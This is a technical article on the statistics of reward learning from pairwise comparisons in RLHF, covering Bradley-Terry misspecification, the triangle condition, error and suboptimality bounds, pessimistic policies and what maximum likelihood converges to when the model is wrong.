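# Statistical guarantees for reward learning from comparisons when the Bradley-Terry model is misspecified

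## The setting, and the ways the choice model can be wrong

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a system, usually a large language model, on people's judgements of its outputs. Annotators compare pairs of outputs, a learner fits a numerical score (the reward) to their choices, and further training steers the system towards outputs with a high fitted reward. The system's policy is the rule by which it picks its outputs. In the offline version of the problem, the learner has only a fixed dataset of comparisons.

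Researchers have proved bounds on the error of the fitted reward and on the loss from acting on it. Most of these bounds assume that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model and that the learner's candidate rewards include the correct one. How far the bounds still hold without these assumptions depends on which assumption fails and, if the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, on how the correct reward is defined.

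### From recorded choices to a policy

Each record in the dataset consists of a prompt x, two responses a and b, and an annotator's choice between them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several language models. The prompt is a question about who is president of South Africa. One response names Jacob Zuma. The other names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking for recent changes, and the annotator chose it.

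The Bradley-Terry model turns rewards into choice probabilities:

P(a preferred to b, given x) = σ( r(x,a) − r(x,b) ), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t).

The logistic function σ serves here as the link function, which turns a difference in reward into a probability. If a has reward 1.5 and b has reward 0.5, the gap is 1 and annotators pick a 73% of the time. A gap of 2 gives 88%, a gap of 3 gives 95%, and equal rewards give an even split. Inverting the formula recovers the reward gap from a choice probability p, as the log-odds log(p/(1−p)). Choice probabilities depend only on reward gaps, so adding a constant to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change them.

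According to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023), Ernst Zermelo published the formula in 1928 in work on chess, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Its main alternative, the Thurstone-Mosteller model, has the same structure but uses the cumulative normal curve (the probit link).

To fit a reward, the learner maximises the log-likelihood of the recorded choices:

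L(r) = Σ log σ( r(x, chosen response) − r(x, rejected response) ), summed over the dataset.

At a fitted gap of 1, a choice that agrees with the reward adds log 0.73 ≈ −0.31 to the sum, and a choice against it adds log 0.27 ≈ −1.31. The learner maximizes the likelihood over a reward class, the set of reward functions it can output. Theory papers mostly use the linear class r(x,a) = θ·φ(x,a), where φ is a fixed list of features and θ holds the weights to learn. The features usually come from the last internal layer of a pre-trained language model (4,096 numbers for LLaMA 7B, in the survey by Liu and colleagues). Fitting θ is then ordinary logistic regression on differences of features.

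Realizability is the assumption that some member of the reward class generates the observed choice probabilities exactly. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) assumes a form of it in which the true reward is linear in known features, with bounded weights, and choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula. This requires that a reward exists, that the link is logistic, and that the reward lies in the class. The model is misspecified if any of these three assumptions fails.

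Assuming that a reward generates the choices greatly reduces the data needed, because ten responses to a prompt have only ten rewards but 45 pairs. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) works through a toy case of this kind in which the assumption is true. An estimator of rewards can then combine all the comparisons that involve a given response, whereas an estimator of unrestricted preferences has to learn each pair from annotations of that pair alone.

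With a fitted reward in hand, the learner chooses a policy. In the analysis by Zhu and colleagues the simplest policy is greedy: for each prompt it takes the response with the highest fitted reward. Language-model training usually adds a penalty on the Kullback-Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) between the new policy and a reference model, since a policy that drifts far may exploit errors in the fitted reward. The usual yardstick for the result is suboptimality:

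SubOpt(π̂) = average over prompts of [ r⋆(x, π⋆(x)) − r⋆(x, π̂(x)) ].

Here r⋆ is the true reward, π⋆ is the policy that maximises it and π̂ is the learned policy. If π̂ gets one unit less true reward than π⋆ on a tenth of prompts and the same reward on the rest, its suboptimality is 0.1.

### The triangle condition

We can check whether any reward could produce a given set of choice probabilities through the logistic link without fitting anything. Log-odds equal reward gaps under Bradley-Terry, so for any three responses a, b and c, the log-odds of a over c must equal the log-odds of a over b plus those of b over c. Hamilton and colleagues trace this condition to I. J. Good, who in 1955 used it as an axiom and derived the Bradley-Terry model from it.

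Suppose annotators prefer a to b 73% of the time and b to c 73% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, they must then prefer a to c 88% of the time. If the real figure is 80%, the log-odds around the cycle from a to b to c and back to a sum to 1 + 1 − 1.39 = 0.61 instead of zero, so no reward function fits all three rates under the logistic link. This can happen without anyone having circular preferences, and in this example the majority preferences still rank a above b and b above c.

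The condition is sufficient as well as necessary. *The Bradley-Terry condition is L_1-testable* (Georgakopoulos and Tyros, 2016) gives a short proof. Let one response be the reference, with reward zero, and let the reward of every other response be its log-odds against the reference. If every triangle through the reference sums to zero, the difference between any two rewards equals the log-odds between those two responses, as Bradley-Terry requires. Checking the triangles through a single response is therefore enough.

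Their result covers the case where every pair has a known probability. Real datasets compare only some pairs. For these, *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) states that some reward fits the choice probabilities if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every closed loop of compared pairs. If the compared pairs connect all the responses, that reward is unique up to a constant. A dataset with just one pair of responses per prompt contains no loops, so some reward fits any choice probabilities on the observed pairs. Any misfit in such data comes from the reward class, which ties together the rewards at different prompts.

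### Three failures

Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, distinguish a wrong preference model from a wrong reward class. The preference model is wrong if its link function is wrong, or if no reward function exists whose differences determine the choice probabilities. The reward class is wrong if it does not contain the true reward. This distinction is useful, but the first case needs splitting, because there is still a reward to recover if only the link function is wrong.

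First, the reward class may not contain the true reward, even when choices follow Bradley-Terry exactly. Suppose annotators prefer answers of middling length, so that responses of one, two and three paragraphs have true rewards 0, 1 and 0. The triangle condition holds, but a class of rewards linear in length cannot fit, because it must assign the same change in reward to the step from one paragraph to two as to the step from two to three. The best fit in the class is a constant reward of ½, which is off by ½ on every response, even though we can add any constant to the rewards without changing the choice probabilities. This ½ is the approximation error ε, the largest gap between the true reward and the best member of the class. Collecting more comparisons does not reduce ε, but adding squared length as a feature brings it to zero.

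When the link is wrong, a true reward exists and choices depend on reward gaps, but not through the logistic function. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) uses a random utility model, in which an annotator picks the response with the higher sum of reward and random noise. The link is logistic only if the noise has a particular distribution. Normal noise gives the probit link, and Hamilton and colleagues report that logit and probit fits are usually very similar in practice. A larger departure appears in the experiments of *Sign-SZPO* (2025), where choices followed a linear link while most of the learning algorithms assumed a logistic one. Most of those algorithms performed significantly worse, and the rewards they learned deviated from the true one.

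Corrupted labels often amount to a wrong link too. If one label in ten flips at random, no response can win more than 90% of its comparisons, however large the reward gap. Annotators who share a reward but differ in reliability have a similar effect. Xing analysed a perceptual task in which 25 participants judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle, and found that the slopes of their logistic curves ranged from 0.45 to 2.70. If we pool equal numbers of annotators from the two extremes, and a, b and c have rewards 2, 1 and 0, the pool prefers a to b 77% of the time and b to c 77% of the time. Bradley-Terry then implies that it prefers a to c 92% of the time, but the actual figure is 85%. The pool violates the triangle condition even though each annotator satisfies it and all of them agree on the reward.

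In the worst case, no reward explains the choices under any link. Georgakopoulos and Tyros give the simplest example, three items in a circle where each beats the next 90% of the time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a less tidy one, in which annotators prefer c to b 64% of the time and d to c 94% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, they would then prefer d to b about 97% of the time, but they prefer b to d 98% of the time. Such patterns can arise when individuals make circular choices, and Ye and colleagues cite studies of this going back to 1954. They can also arise from pooling people who want different things, since a population can violate the condition even if each member has their own reward and follows Bradley-Terry perfectly.

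A violated triangle condition does not by itself show whether the link is wrong or no underlying reward exists. Two weaker conditions, which *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) uses to classify models of paired comparison, help distinguish these cases. Linear stochastic transitivity holds if some increasing link function turns reward differences into choice probabilities, as in both the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models. Weak stochastic transitivity requires only that majority preferences contain no cycles, and it is the weakest condition that guarantees an overall ordering compatible with every pairwise majority. If it fails, changing the link does not help. If it holds but linear stochastic transitivity fails, the majorities give a consistent ranking, but no single link turns any reward into the observed probabilities.

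The difficulty appears in real votes. Xing analyzed 15,001 decisive votes on 74 pairs of language models from the public comparison site Chatbot Arena, and measured how much of the variation in log-odds was circular, meaning that no assignment of scores could reproduce it. The share was 4.2%, against an average of 2.5% from sampling noise alone (p = 0.008). The misfit is small, about 0.003 bits per comparison, and the evidence weakens to p = 0.06 when ties count as half a win for each side. Xing concludes that no scalar score represents these votes. However, the test uses log-odds, so it rejects only a scalar score with a logistic link, and a different link could account for some of the excess.

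### What the true reward is

Suboptimality depends on the true reward r⋆, so r⋆ must be defined first. This is easy if the only problem is that the reward class is too small. The log-odds then determine the reward up to a constant for each prompt, and the constant cancels because suboptimality compares two responses to the same prompt. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) defines the true reward this way, as the one underlying the preference model.

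That definition equates value with whatever drives the choices. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that Bradley-Terry holds automatically if a dataset's builder draws every winning response from one generator and every losing response, independently, from another. The reward is then the log of the ratio between the two generators' probabilities, whether or not anyone values the responses that way. Xing makes a related point about annotators who consistently favor, say, familiar formats. Their preference adds to the reward, so the triangle condition still holds and the model fits perfectly, but the fitted reward can rank a worse answer first.

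Under a wrong link, the true reward is the quantity inside the unknown link, and its scale is no longer fixed. Doubling every reward and compressing the link to match leaves all choice probabilities unchanged, so a suboptimality of 0.1 means nothing until someone fixes the units. Kallus avoids the problem by aiming at a policy instead: the one with the highest reward among those within a fixed divergence from the reference model. That policy stays the same if the reward shifts by a constant at each prompt or changes scale overall. (Realizability, for Kallus, means that this best policy belongs to the learner's policy class, which is a different assumption from the one defined above.)

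The problem is harder if the distortion varies from pair to pair. Xing defines a "deliberative" reward, the evaluation an annotator would give after considering everything relevant, and assumes that limited attention shrinks some reward gaps more than others. With deliberative rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, uneven attention can make the Bradley-Terry fit rank B above A even though the majority chooses correctly on every pair. If annotators may also have default leanings that differ by pair, Xing proves that every candidate reward is consistent with the same choice probabilities. A guarantee about deliberative reward therefore needs information from outside the comparisons.

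If no reward explains the choices, the analyst has to choose a target to estimate. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, choose average utility across users, each of whom has their own Bradley-Terry model. They describe the single fitted reward as belonging to a "mythical user". Liu and colleagues list other candidates, including a utility for each subgroup, a personalised utility and a robust aggregate. They regard the choice of target as the central statistical problem when annotators are diverse. Ye and colleagues keep r⋆ in their suboptimality formula even when the preference model is wrong. This is coherent, but if no reward explains the choices, r⋆ has to be defined by something other than the choice probabilities.

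### Three quantities to bound

A guarantee can concern any of three quantities:

- Parameter error, the distance between the fitted weights and the true ones. Zhu and colleagues weight the distance by the feature differences in the data, which makes it the root-mean-square error of the fitted reward gaps over the compared pairs (they also add a small regularising term).
- Ranking error, the share of pairs that the fitted reward puts in the wrong order. "Wrong" can mean against the true reward or against the majority of annotators.
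- Policy value, which suboptimality measures.

A good bound on one of these may not give a good bound on another. An error of 0.3 in a reward gap doesn't change the ranking if the true gap is 3, but may reverse it if the true gap is 0.1. In the *Sign-SZPO* experiments, an algorithm called ZPG still learned useful behaviour under the wrong link because it got the sign of value differences right, even though it got their size wrong. Policy value depends on the responses the policy picks, which may be very different from those annotators compared.

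Misspecification also affects the three measures differently. Parameter error is undefined when the true reward is outside the class, because there are no true weights to compare against. The natural substitute is the limit parameter, which maximum likelihood approaches with unlimited data. Ranking error against the majority is still well defined in all three failures, but it cannot reach zero when majorities are circular, because any ranking of three responses in a circle gets at least one pair wrong. Policy value can be measured only after someone has chosen a target.

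## What is guaranteed when the model is correct

If annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model and the reward class contains the true reward, the fitted reward converges to the true one on the kinds of pairs annotators compared. The suboptimality of a policy chosen with suitable caution then shrinks as the dataset grows. The proofs of both results use realizability at a few identifiable steps.

### The error of the fitted reward

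Zhu and colleagues prove the standard result for linear rewards. The true reward is θ⋆·φ(x,a), with d features. No feature vector is longer than L, and no weight vector in the class is longer than B. For a comparison between a and b, let z = φ(x,a) − φ(x,b). The true reward gap is then θ⋆·z and the fitted gap is θ̂·z. Their Lemma 3.1 bounds the root-mean-square difference between the two over the n compared pairs. With probability at least 1 − δ,

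‖θ̂ − θ⋆‖_S ≤ (C/κ) · √( (d + log(1/δ)) / n ).

Here S is the average of z zᵀ over the data, ‖u‖_S means √(uᵀSu), and C is a numerical constant. The full statement also adds λI to S, where I is the identity matrix and λ is small, in case some direction is orthogonal to every z in the data. It adds a corresponding term λB² under the square root. Taking λ proportional to 1/n preserves the rate.

The curvature constant κ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the reward gaps the class allows. If those gaps go up to M, then κ = 1/(2 + e^M + e^−M), which is 0.197 at M = 1, about 0.105 at M = 2 and 0.0066 at M = 5. It falls quickly because large gaps produce nearly unanimous choices. Annotators choose the higher-reward response 99.3% of the time at a gap of 5 and 99.8% at a gap of 6, so telling these gaps apart takes many labels. The sample size the bound requires grows as 1/κ², so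 it is about 250 times larger at M = 5 than at M = 2.

If we use the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B and ignore C and δ, the bound guarantees a root-mean-square error of 0.1 after about 37 million comparisons when M = 2, and after about 9 billion when M = 5. These are worst-case figures, calculated as if every pair's gap were at the edge of the allowed range. Many real pairs have gaps near zero, where the slope is near its maximum of 0.25.

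### Where the proof uses realizability

Below, ℓ(θ) is the average negative log-likelihood, y is a label that equals 1 if the annotator chose a and 0 otherwise, and Δ = θ̂ − θ⋆ is the error.

The proof starts with the curvature of the loss. The second derivative of ℓ at θ is the average of σ′(θ·z) z zᵀ, and σ′ is at least κ throughout the class. It follows that

ℓ(θ̂) − ℓ(θ⋆) − ∇ℓ(θ⋆)·Δ ≥ (κ/2) ‖Δ‖²_S.

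The labels do not appear in the second derivative, so this inequality holds for any two members of the class, whether or not the model is correct.

Next, ℓ(θ̂) ≤ ℓ(θ⋆), because θ̂ minimises the loss over a class that contains θ⋆. This uses realizability only mildly, since the same inequality holds with any other member of the class in place of θ⋆. Combining the two inequalities gives

(κ/2) ‖Δ‖²_S ≤ −∇ℓ(θ⋆)·Δ.

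The error is therefore small if the gradient of the loss at the true parameter is small. That gradient is

∇ℓ(θ⋆) = −(1/n) Σ ( y − σ(θ⋆·z) ) z.

This step of the proof needs full realizability. If annotators choose a with probability exactly σ(θ⋆·z), every term in the sum has mean zero. The average of n such independent terms shrinks as 1/√n, and its length in the norm that matches S is about √(d/n). Dividing by κ gives the lemma.

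Suppose instead that, for one pair, the model predicts that annotators choose a with probability 88%, but they choose it only 80% of the time. The bracket for that pair then averages −0.08, however many labels the learner collects. Unless such biases cancel across pairs, the gradient at θ⋆ does not shrink to zero, and the estimator converges to a parameter other than θ⋆.

The proof requires only that the pairwise probabilities be correct. Zhu and colleagues also consider annotators who rank K responses according to the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings. The developers of InstructGPT, an early language model trained with RLHF, split each ranking into its K(K−1)/2 pairs and fitted them as separate comparisons. Pairs from the same ranking are not independent, so the objective is not a true likelihood. But each pair on its own still follows Bradley-Terry, so the gradient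 still has mean zero at θ⋆ and the same rate holds.

### An accurate reward and a bad policy

Lemma 3.1 bounds the average error over compared pairs, but a policy may rely on a feature that those pairs hardly test. Zhu and colleagues show this with an example that has a single prompt, four responses, and true weights of (−1, 0.1, 0.9).

| Response | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
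| a2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 |
| a3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| a4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

The dataset contains n − 1 comparisons of a1 with a2 and one comparison of a2 with a3. Only the last gives any information about the first weight. The worse response, a2, wins it 27% of the time. When a2 wins, the fitted first weight is usually positive, and the greedy policy takes a1 or a2 instead of a4, which lowers the reward by at least 1.

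Theorem 3.9 states that the greedy policy's expected suboptimality is at least 0.1 for every n above 1. The published proof covers only n above 500, but the same example works for smaller n. After an upset win for a2, the greedy policy still chooses a suboptimal action unless a1 wins at least about 80% of its comparisons with a2. a1 is most likely to win that often at n = 2, with probability 52%, so the expected suboptimality is never below about 0.12. It tends to 0.27 as n grows. The bad first weight affects only one comparison in n, so it adds almost nothing to the root-mean-square error, and Lemma 3.1 holds throughout.

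### The pessimistic policy

The remedy is pessimism, which means choosing the policy with the best worst-case value over all rewards that the data leave plausible. Zhu and colleagues take as plausible every weight vector in the class that lies within a distance ρ of θ̂, where ρ is the bound in Lemma 3.1. For a policy π, let φ_π be the average feature vector of the responses it picks. Apart from the limit on the length of θ, its worst-case value is

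Ĵ(π) = θ̂·(φ_π − v) − ρ ‖φ_π − v‖_{S⁻¹}.

The first term is the fitted value, and the second is a penalty that is large if the policy relies on feature directions that the data rarely cover. The learner picks the policy with the highest Ĵ.

The penalty includes a fixed vector v because comparisons give information only about differences between responses. If two responses have features (1,1) and (1,0), comparing them tests only the second feature, so the weight on the first stays unknown. With v = 0, the penalty on the first response grows without limit as λ goes to zero, even though the first feature doesn't affect the choice between the two. With v = (1,0), the penalty factor is at most 1. The paper's rule of thumb is to set v to the most common feature vector in the data.

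Theorem 3.2 bounds the result. With probability at least 1 − δ, and with C again a constant,

SubOpt(π̂) ≤ (C/κ) · √( (d + log(1/δ)) / n ) · Λ, where Λ = ‖φ_π⋆ − v‖_{S⁻¹}.

Λ is the coverage coefficient of the optimal policy. For example, suppose that φ_π⋆ differs from v by one unit of a single feature, that a fraction q of the compared pairs differ by one unit of that feature, and that the feature is uncorrelated with the others in the data. Then Λ = 1/√q. If one pair in a hundred differs in the feature, Λ is 10, and the bound requires 100 times as many comparisons as it would if every pair did.

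The proof splits the suboptimality into three brackets, where J(π) = θ⋆·(φ_π − v) is the true value:

SubOpt(π̂) = [J(π⋆) − Ĵ(π⋆)] + [Ĵ(π⋆) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

- J(π⋆) − Ĵ(π⋆) is at most 2ρΛ, because θ⋆ lies in the confidence set and no two members of the set are more than 2ρ apart.
- Ĵ(π⋆) − Ĵ(π̂) is at most zero, because π̂ maximises Ĵ.
- Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂) is at most zero, because a minimum over a set that contains θ⋆ cannot exceed the value at θ⋆.

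The proof uses realizability to show that the confidence set contains θ⋆, through the mean-zero gradient in Lemma 3.1. Because the set contains θ⋆, the bound requires the data to cover only π⋆, not the policy that the learner picks. If the set misses θ⋆, the last bracket can be positive, and the theorem does not bound it. The argument also works with any other policy in place of π⋆, so the learner competes with every policy that the data cover well.

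In the four-response example, take v = 0. If the set contains the true weights, the worst-case values of a1 and a2 are no higher than their true rewards, −0.9 and −1. The features of a3 are all zero, so its value is 0 under any weights. The pessimistic learner therefore picks a3 or a4 and loses at most 0.1. Since Λ is close to 1 for a4, the bound on the learner's loss shrinks as 1/√n. Zhu and colleagues simulated the example 100 times at each sample size, from 10 to 500 comparisons. The error of the fitted weights, measured in the norm of Lemma 3.1, fell as the sample size grew. The greedy policy stayed poor, while the pessimistic policy's suboptimality fell towards zero.

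No algorithm can improve the dependence on d, n and Λ by more than a constant factor. Theorem 3.10 shows that for d above 6, Λ at least 2 and n at least a constant times dΛ², every algorithm has suboptimality at least a constant times Λ√(d/n) on some problem with coverage coefficient at most Λ. The proof uses d/3 prompts. On each prompt, one response is slightly better or slightly worse than another, and only a fraction 2/Λ² of the comparisons help determine which. With too few comparisons, any algorithm must guess the better response on many prompts.

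This lower bound does not contain the factor 1/κ because the hard problems in its proof have small reward gaps, for which κ is close to its maximum of 0.25. The upper and lower bounds therefore match if M is fixed, but they leave open whether the upper bound's steep growth with M is unavoidable or comes from the method of proof.

### General reward classes

The argument so far depends on rewards being linear in θ. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses an argument that compares likelihoods directly and works for any finite reward class with N members.

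For a candidate reward r, let P_r(y) be the probability it gives to the annotator's choice y on some pair, and let P⋆(y) be the true probability. The proof looks at the square root of the ratio P_r(y)/P⋆(y). Its average over the annotator's possible choices is

Σ_y P⋆(y) √( P_r(y)/P⋆(y) ) = Σ_y √( P_r(y) P⋆(y) ) = 1 − H²/2,

where H² = Σ_y ( √P_r(y) − √P⋆(y) )² is the squared Hellinger distance, a measure of how far apart the two distributions are. The average is below 1 unless the candidate is exactly right on that pair. Over n independent comparisons these factors multiply, so a wrong candidate is very unlikely to match the likelihood of the truth. Markov's inequality and a union bound over the candidates make this precise. With probability at least 1 − δ, every r in the class satisfies

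Σ H² ≤ 2 log(N/δ) + Σ log( P⋆(y)/P_r(y) ),

with both sums over the dataset. Nothing up to here assumes the Bradley-Terry model or realizability, because P⋆ can be any set of choice probabilities.

Now let r be the fitted reward r̂. If the class contains the true reward, the likelihood of r̂ is at least as high as that of the true reward, so the last sum is at most zero and can be dropped. The total squared distance over all n pairs is then at most 2 log(N/δ) for any n. This step has the same role as the mean-zero gradient in Lemma 3.1. If no member of the class is correct, the last sum typically grows in proportion to n, and the average error per pair stops shrinking.

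A further step turns probabilities into rewards. H² is at least the squared error in the choice probability, and an error of t in a reward gap changes the probability by at least κt. The mean squared error of the fitted reward gaps is therefore at most 2 log(N/δ)/(κ²n). This conversion relies on the link function being the right one. With a wrong link, accurate choice probabilities can go together with inaccurate reward gaps. (The constants printed by Wu and colleagues are smaller, because their proof omits a factor of ½ in one place and a square in another. The rate is unaffected.)

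Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, build a pessimistic algorithm, FREEHAND, for general classes. It allows any increasing link function, provided that the learner knows it, and it handles comparisons of whole trajectories, meaning sequences of states and actions. A single response to a prompt is the one-step case. The algorithm has three steps:

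1. Fit r̂ by maximum likelihood.
2. Keep every reward in the class whose log-likelihood is within a margin ζ of the maximum.
3. Choose the policy π that maximises the smallest value, over the rewards kept, of π's expected reward minus the expected reward of a reference distribution.

Subtracting the reference serves the same purpose as v above. The margin ζ is a constant times log(N/δ), where N is now the number of narrow bands of functions needed to cover an infinite class. For linear rewards, log N is about d, up to logarithmic factors.

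The coverage condition compares errors directly instead of using features. For a candidate r, take the error in its reward gap between two responses. The coverage coefficient is the average of this error when one response comes from the target policy and the other from the reference, divided by its root-mean-square size over the pairs in the data, for the candidate that makes the ratio largest. If no candidate gives a positive ratio, the coefficient is zero. In the linear case it is no larger than Λ, with v set to the average features of the reference. Theorem 1 then bounds the loss relative to the target policy by a constant times

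(coverage coefficient / κ) · √( log(N/δ) / n ).

Zhan and colleagues assume that r⋆ belongs to the class. By the likelihood inequality above, the log-likelihood of r⋆ is then within 2 log(N/δ) of the maximum, so a suitable ζ keeps r⋆ in the confidence set, and every other reward in the set must have accurate gaps on the data. The algorithm relies on this assumption because step 2 selects only members of the class, so if r⋆ is outside the class, no value of ζ can put it in the set.

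If the target policy is the reference distribution itself, the coverage coefficient is zero, so with high probability the learned policy is at least as good as the reference, without any coverage assumption. When the reference is one side of the recorded pairs, this guarantees a policy no worse than the one that generated those responses. The guarantee still requires r⋆ to be in the confidence set.

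Coverage is hard to satisfy for long trajectories. Suppose that at each of ten steps, the target policy reaches any given state and action at most twice as often as they appear in the data. The target policy can still produce a whole trajectory up to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as often as it appears in the data. Zhan and colleagues prove that coverage at each step is not enough when annotators compare whole trajectories. On some problems with coverage at each step, every algorithm has a loss that does not shrink as n grows.

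### When the greedy policy is enough

Wu and colleagues show that the learner does not need pessimism if its objective includes a Kullback-Leibler penalty. Their objective is expected reward minus 1/η times the divergence from a reference policy, with rewards between 0 and 1. Under this objective, the best policy for any candidate reward gives each response a probability between e^−η and e^η times its probability under the reference policy. Data that cover the reference policy therefore cover every policy the learner might choose.

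The loss in this objective is also proportional to the square of the reward error, so it shrinks as 1/n instead of 1/√n. However, the required sample size contains the factor η·e^(2η). Weakening the penalty by raising η from 1 to 5 multiplies this factor by about 15,000, which removes most of the benefit. The result does not contradict the four-response example, because a4 never appears in those comparisons and the coverage coefficient in the theorem is therefore infinite if the reference policy gives a4 any probability.

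### Nonlinear rewards with many parameters

The likelihood argument bounds the error of the reward function. Bounding the error of the parameters is harder if the reward is nonlinear in them, as in a neural network. Zhu and colleagues give a bound for smooth nonlinear rewards, but it contains a term that does not go to zero as n grows, even when the model is correct.

*A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) removes this term, which comes from a sum of the errors y − σ(gap) multiplied by the second derivatives of the reward gaps. The earlier proof replaces that sum with a constant, but the new one shows that most of the sum averages out because the errors have mean zero. The parameter error then goes to zero as n grows, if the parameter range B is small enough and the gradients of the reward gaps cover every direction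 in parameter space.

That coverage condition requires at least as many comparisons as parameters, so it fails for a large network trained on a smaller dataset. The paper reports a test on a simulated running robot, using a network with 84 parameters and labels generated from the simulator's own reward. Adding 50 samples chosen to improve coverage raised the network's accuracy on comparisons from 73% to 96%, while adding 50 random samples raised it to 77%.

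Chen and colleagues also report a tighter bound for linear rewards, but at large n the improvement comes from holding λ fixed in the older bound, and it disappears if λ is chosen proportional to 1/n. Their proof still assumes that the true parameter is in the class, and they list the case where it is not as an open problem.

### The range of reward gaps

Because κ falls so fast, two bounds that look alike can differ greatly if they allow different ranges of reward gaps.

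| Source | Assumption on rewards | Largest gap M |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, linear | features up to length L, weights up to length B | 2LB |
| Zhan and colleagues | between 0 and r_max | r_max |
| Wu and colleagues | between 0 and 1 | 1 |
| Chen and colleagues | between −b₀ and b₀ | 2b₀ |

The printed version of Lemma 3.1 uses LB in the formula for κ, but its proof bounds the gaps by 2LB, since the difference between two feature vectors can be twice as long as either. With LB = 2.5, the printed formula gives κ = 0.070, but the correct value is 0.0066, which raises the required sample size by a factor of about 110. Zhan and colleagues use κ for the reciprocal of this constant, so it appears in the numerator of their bound.

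The analyst chooses M before seeing the data. A smaller M tightens every bound above but makes realizability harder to satisfy. A class that allows gaps of at most 2 cannot represent a pair on which annotators agree more than 88% of the time, so a dataset with such pairs violates the assumption behind the bounds.

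## What maximum likelihood converges to when the model is wrong

If the model is wrong, maximum likelihood converges to the member of the reward class whose choice probabilities are closest to the real ones on average over the dataset. This average weights each pair by how often annotators compared it, so the selection of pairs can determine which response gets the highest fitted reward.

### The closest member of the class

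For a given pair, let p be the probability that annotators choose a over b, and let q = σ(r(x,a) − r(x,b)) be the probability that a candidate reward r assigns to that choice. Let w be the pair's share of all comparisons. With unlimited data, the average negative log-likelihood of r is

ℓ(r) = Σ w [ −p log q − (1−p) log(1−q) ], summed over the pairs.

Adding and subtracting the entropy of the choice, H(p) = −p log p − (1−p) log(1−p), splits this into two sums:

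ℓ(r) = Σ w H(p) + Σ w KL(p‖q), where KL(p‖q) = p log(p/q) + (1−p) log((1−p)/(1−q)).

The first sum does not depend on r, so maximum likelihood minimises the second, which is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between true and fitted choice probabilities. Pukdee and colleagues prove this for the Bradley-Terry loss without assuming that any reward generated the choices. The average divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if q equals p on every compared pair.

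The divergence penalises overconfidence heavily. If annotators choose option a 80% of the time, the divergence is 0.43 for a fitted probability of 99% and 0.08 for one of 61%, although both are off by 19 percentage points.

The same argument applies to any parametric model. Stanford's lecture notes *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) give the general theorem. If the divergence has a unique minimum, then under regularity conditions the estimator converges to the parameter that attains it. This is the limit parameter, written θ† below. The notes cite White's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (1982) for the rigorous version of the theorem.

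For a linear class, setting the derivative of ℓ to zero gives the score equation:

Σ w ( p − σ(θ†·z) ) z = 0.

In the proof of Lemma 3.1, this bracketed term had mean zero on every pair because of realizability. Here only the weighted sum over pairs is zero, so the model can overestimate p on some pairs as long as errors on other pairs offset this.

Pukdee and colleagues tested the convergence on synthetic data with 16 items and a small neural network. They generated one dataset from a Bradley-Terry model and another from choice probabilities altered so that no reward fits them but the closest reward stays the same. As the number of comparisons grew from 128 to 131,072, the error relative to that closest reward fell from 0.24 to 0.10 on the first dataset and from 0.25 to 0.07 on the second. The average error in the choice probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points on the first dataset,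 but only from 10.2 to 6.6 on the second, where even the closest reward gets the probabilities wrong.

### When the limit is unique

In a linear class, θ† exists and is unique if the feature differences of the compared pairs span the feature space and annotators are not unanimous on any pair. The first condition makes the loss strictly convex, so it has at most one minimizer. Together, the two conditions make the loss grow without bound in every direction, so a minimizer exists. Capping the norm of θ also guarantees a minimizer, but it may lie on the boundary, where the score equation need not hold.

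If the comparisons carry no information about some direction in parameter space, many parameters minimize the expected negative log-likelihood. These parameters all give the same preference probabilities for the compared pairs but can give different ones for other pairs. Xing proves that when each response has its own score, the limit is unique up to an additive constant if the compared pairs connect all the responses.

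The likelihood for a finite dataset can lack a maximum even if the limit exists, for example if one response happens to win all its comparisons and its fitted reward grows without bound. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (Bong and Rinaldo, 2021) studies when the estimator exists for arbitrary sets of compared pairs, including pairs on which annotators are almost unanimous. With neural networks, two quite different rewards can also fit equally well. The theorem's uniqueness condition then fails, and the estimator may approach one reward on some datasets and the other on the rest.

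### The limit depends on the pairs

The weights w usually affect the limit if the model is wrong, but not if it is correct, because the true reward then makes every term of the divergence zero. In the earlier example, responses of one, two and three paragraphs have rewards 0, 1 and 0, and the reward class is linear in length. The fitted reward rises by 1 per paragraph if annotators compare only one-paragraph with two-paragraph responses, falls by 1 per paragraph if they compare only two-paragraph with three-paragraph responses, and is constant if they compare all three pairs equally often.

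*Models as Approximations II* (2016), a paper on regression in general, proposes calling a model misspecified if its target changes with the distribution of the inputs. Its companion, *Models as Approximations I* (2014), points out that two studies with the same variables and the same model can therefore estimate different parameter values, and that a model looks closer to correct over a narrow range of inputs. The length example is an extreme case, because the model fits each of the first two datasets perfectly but with slopes of opposite sign.

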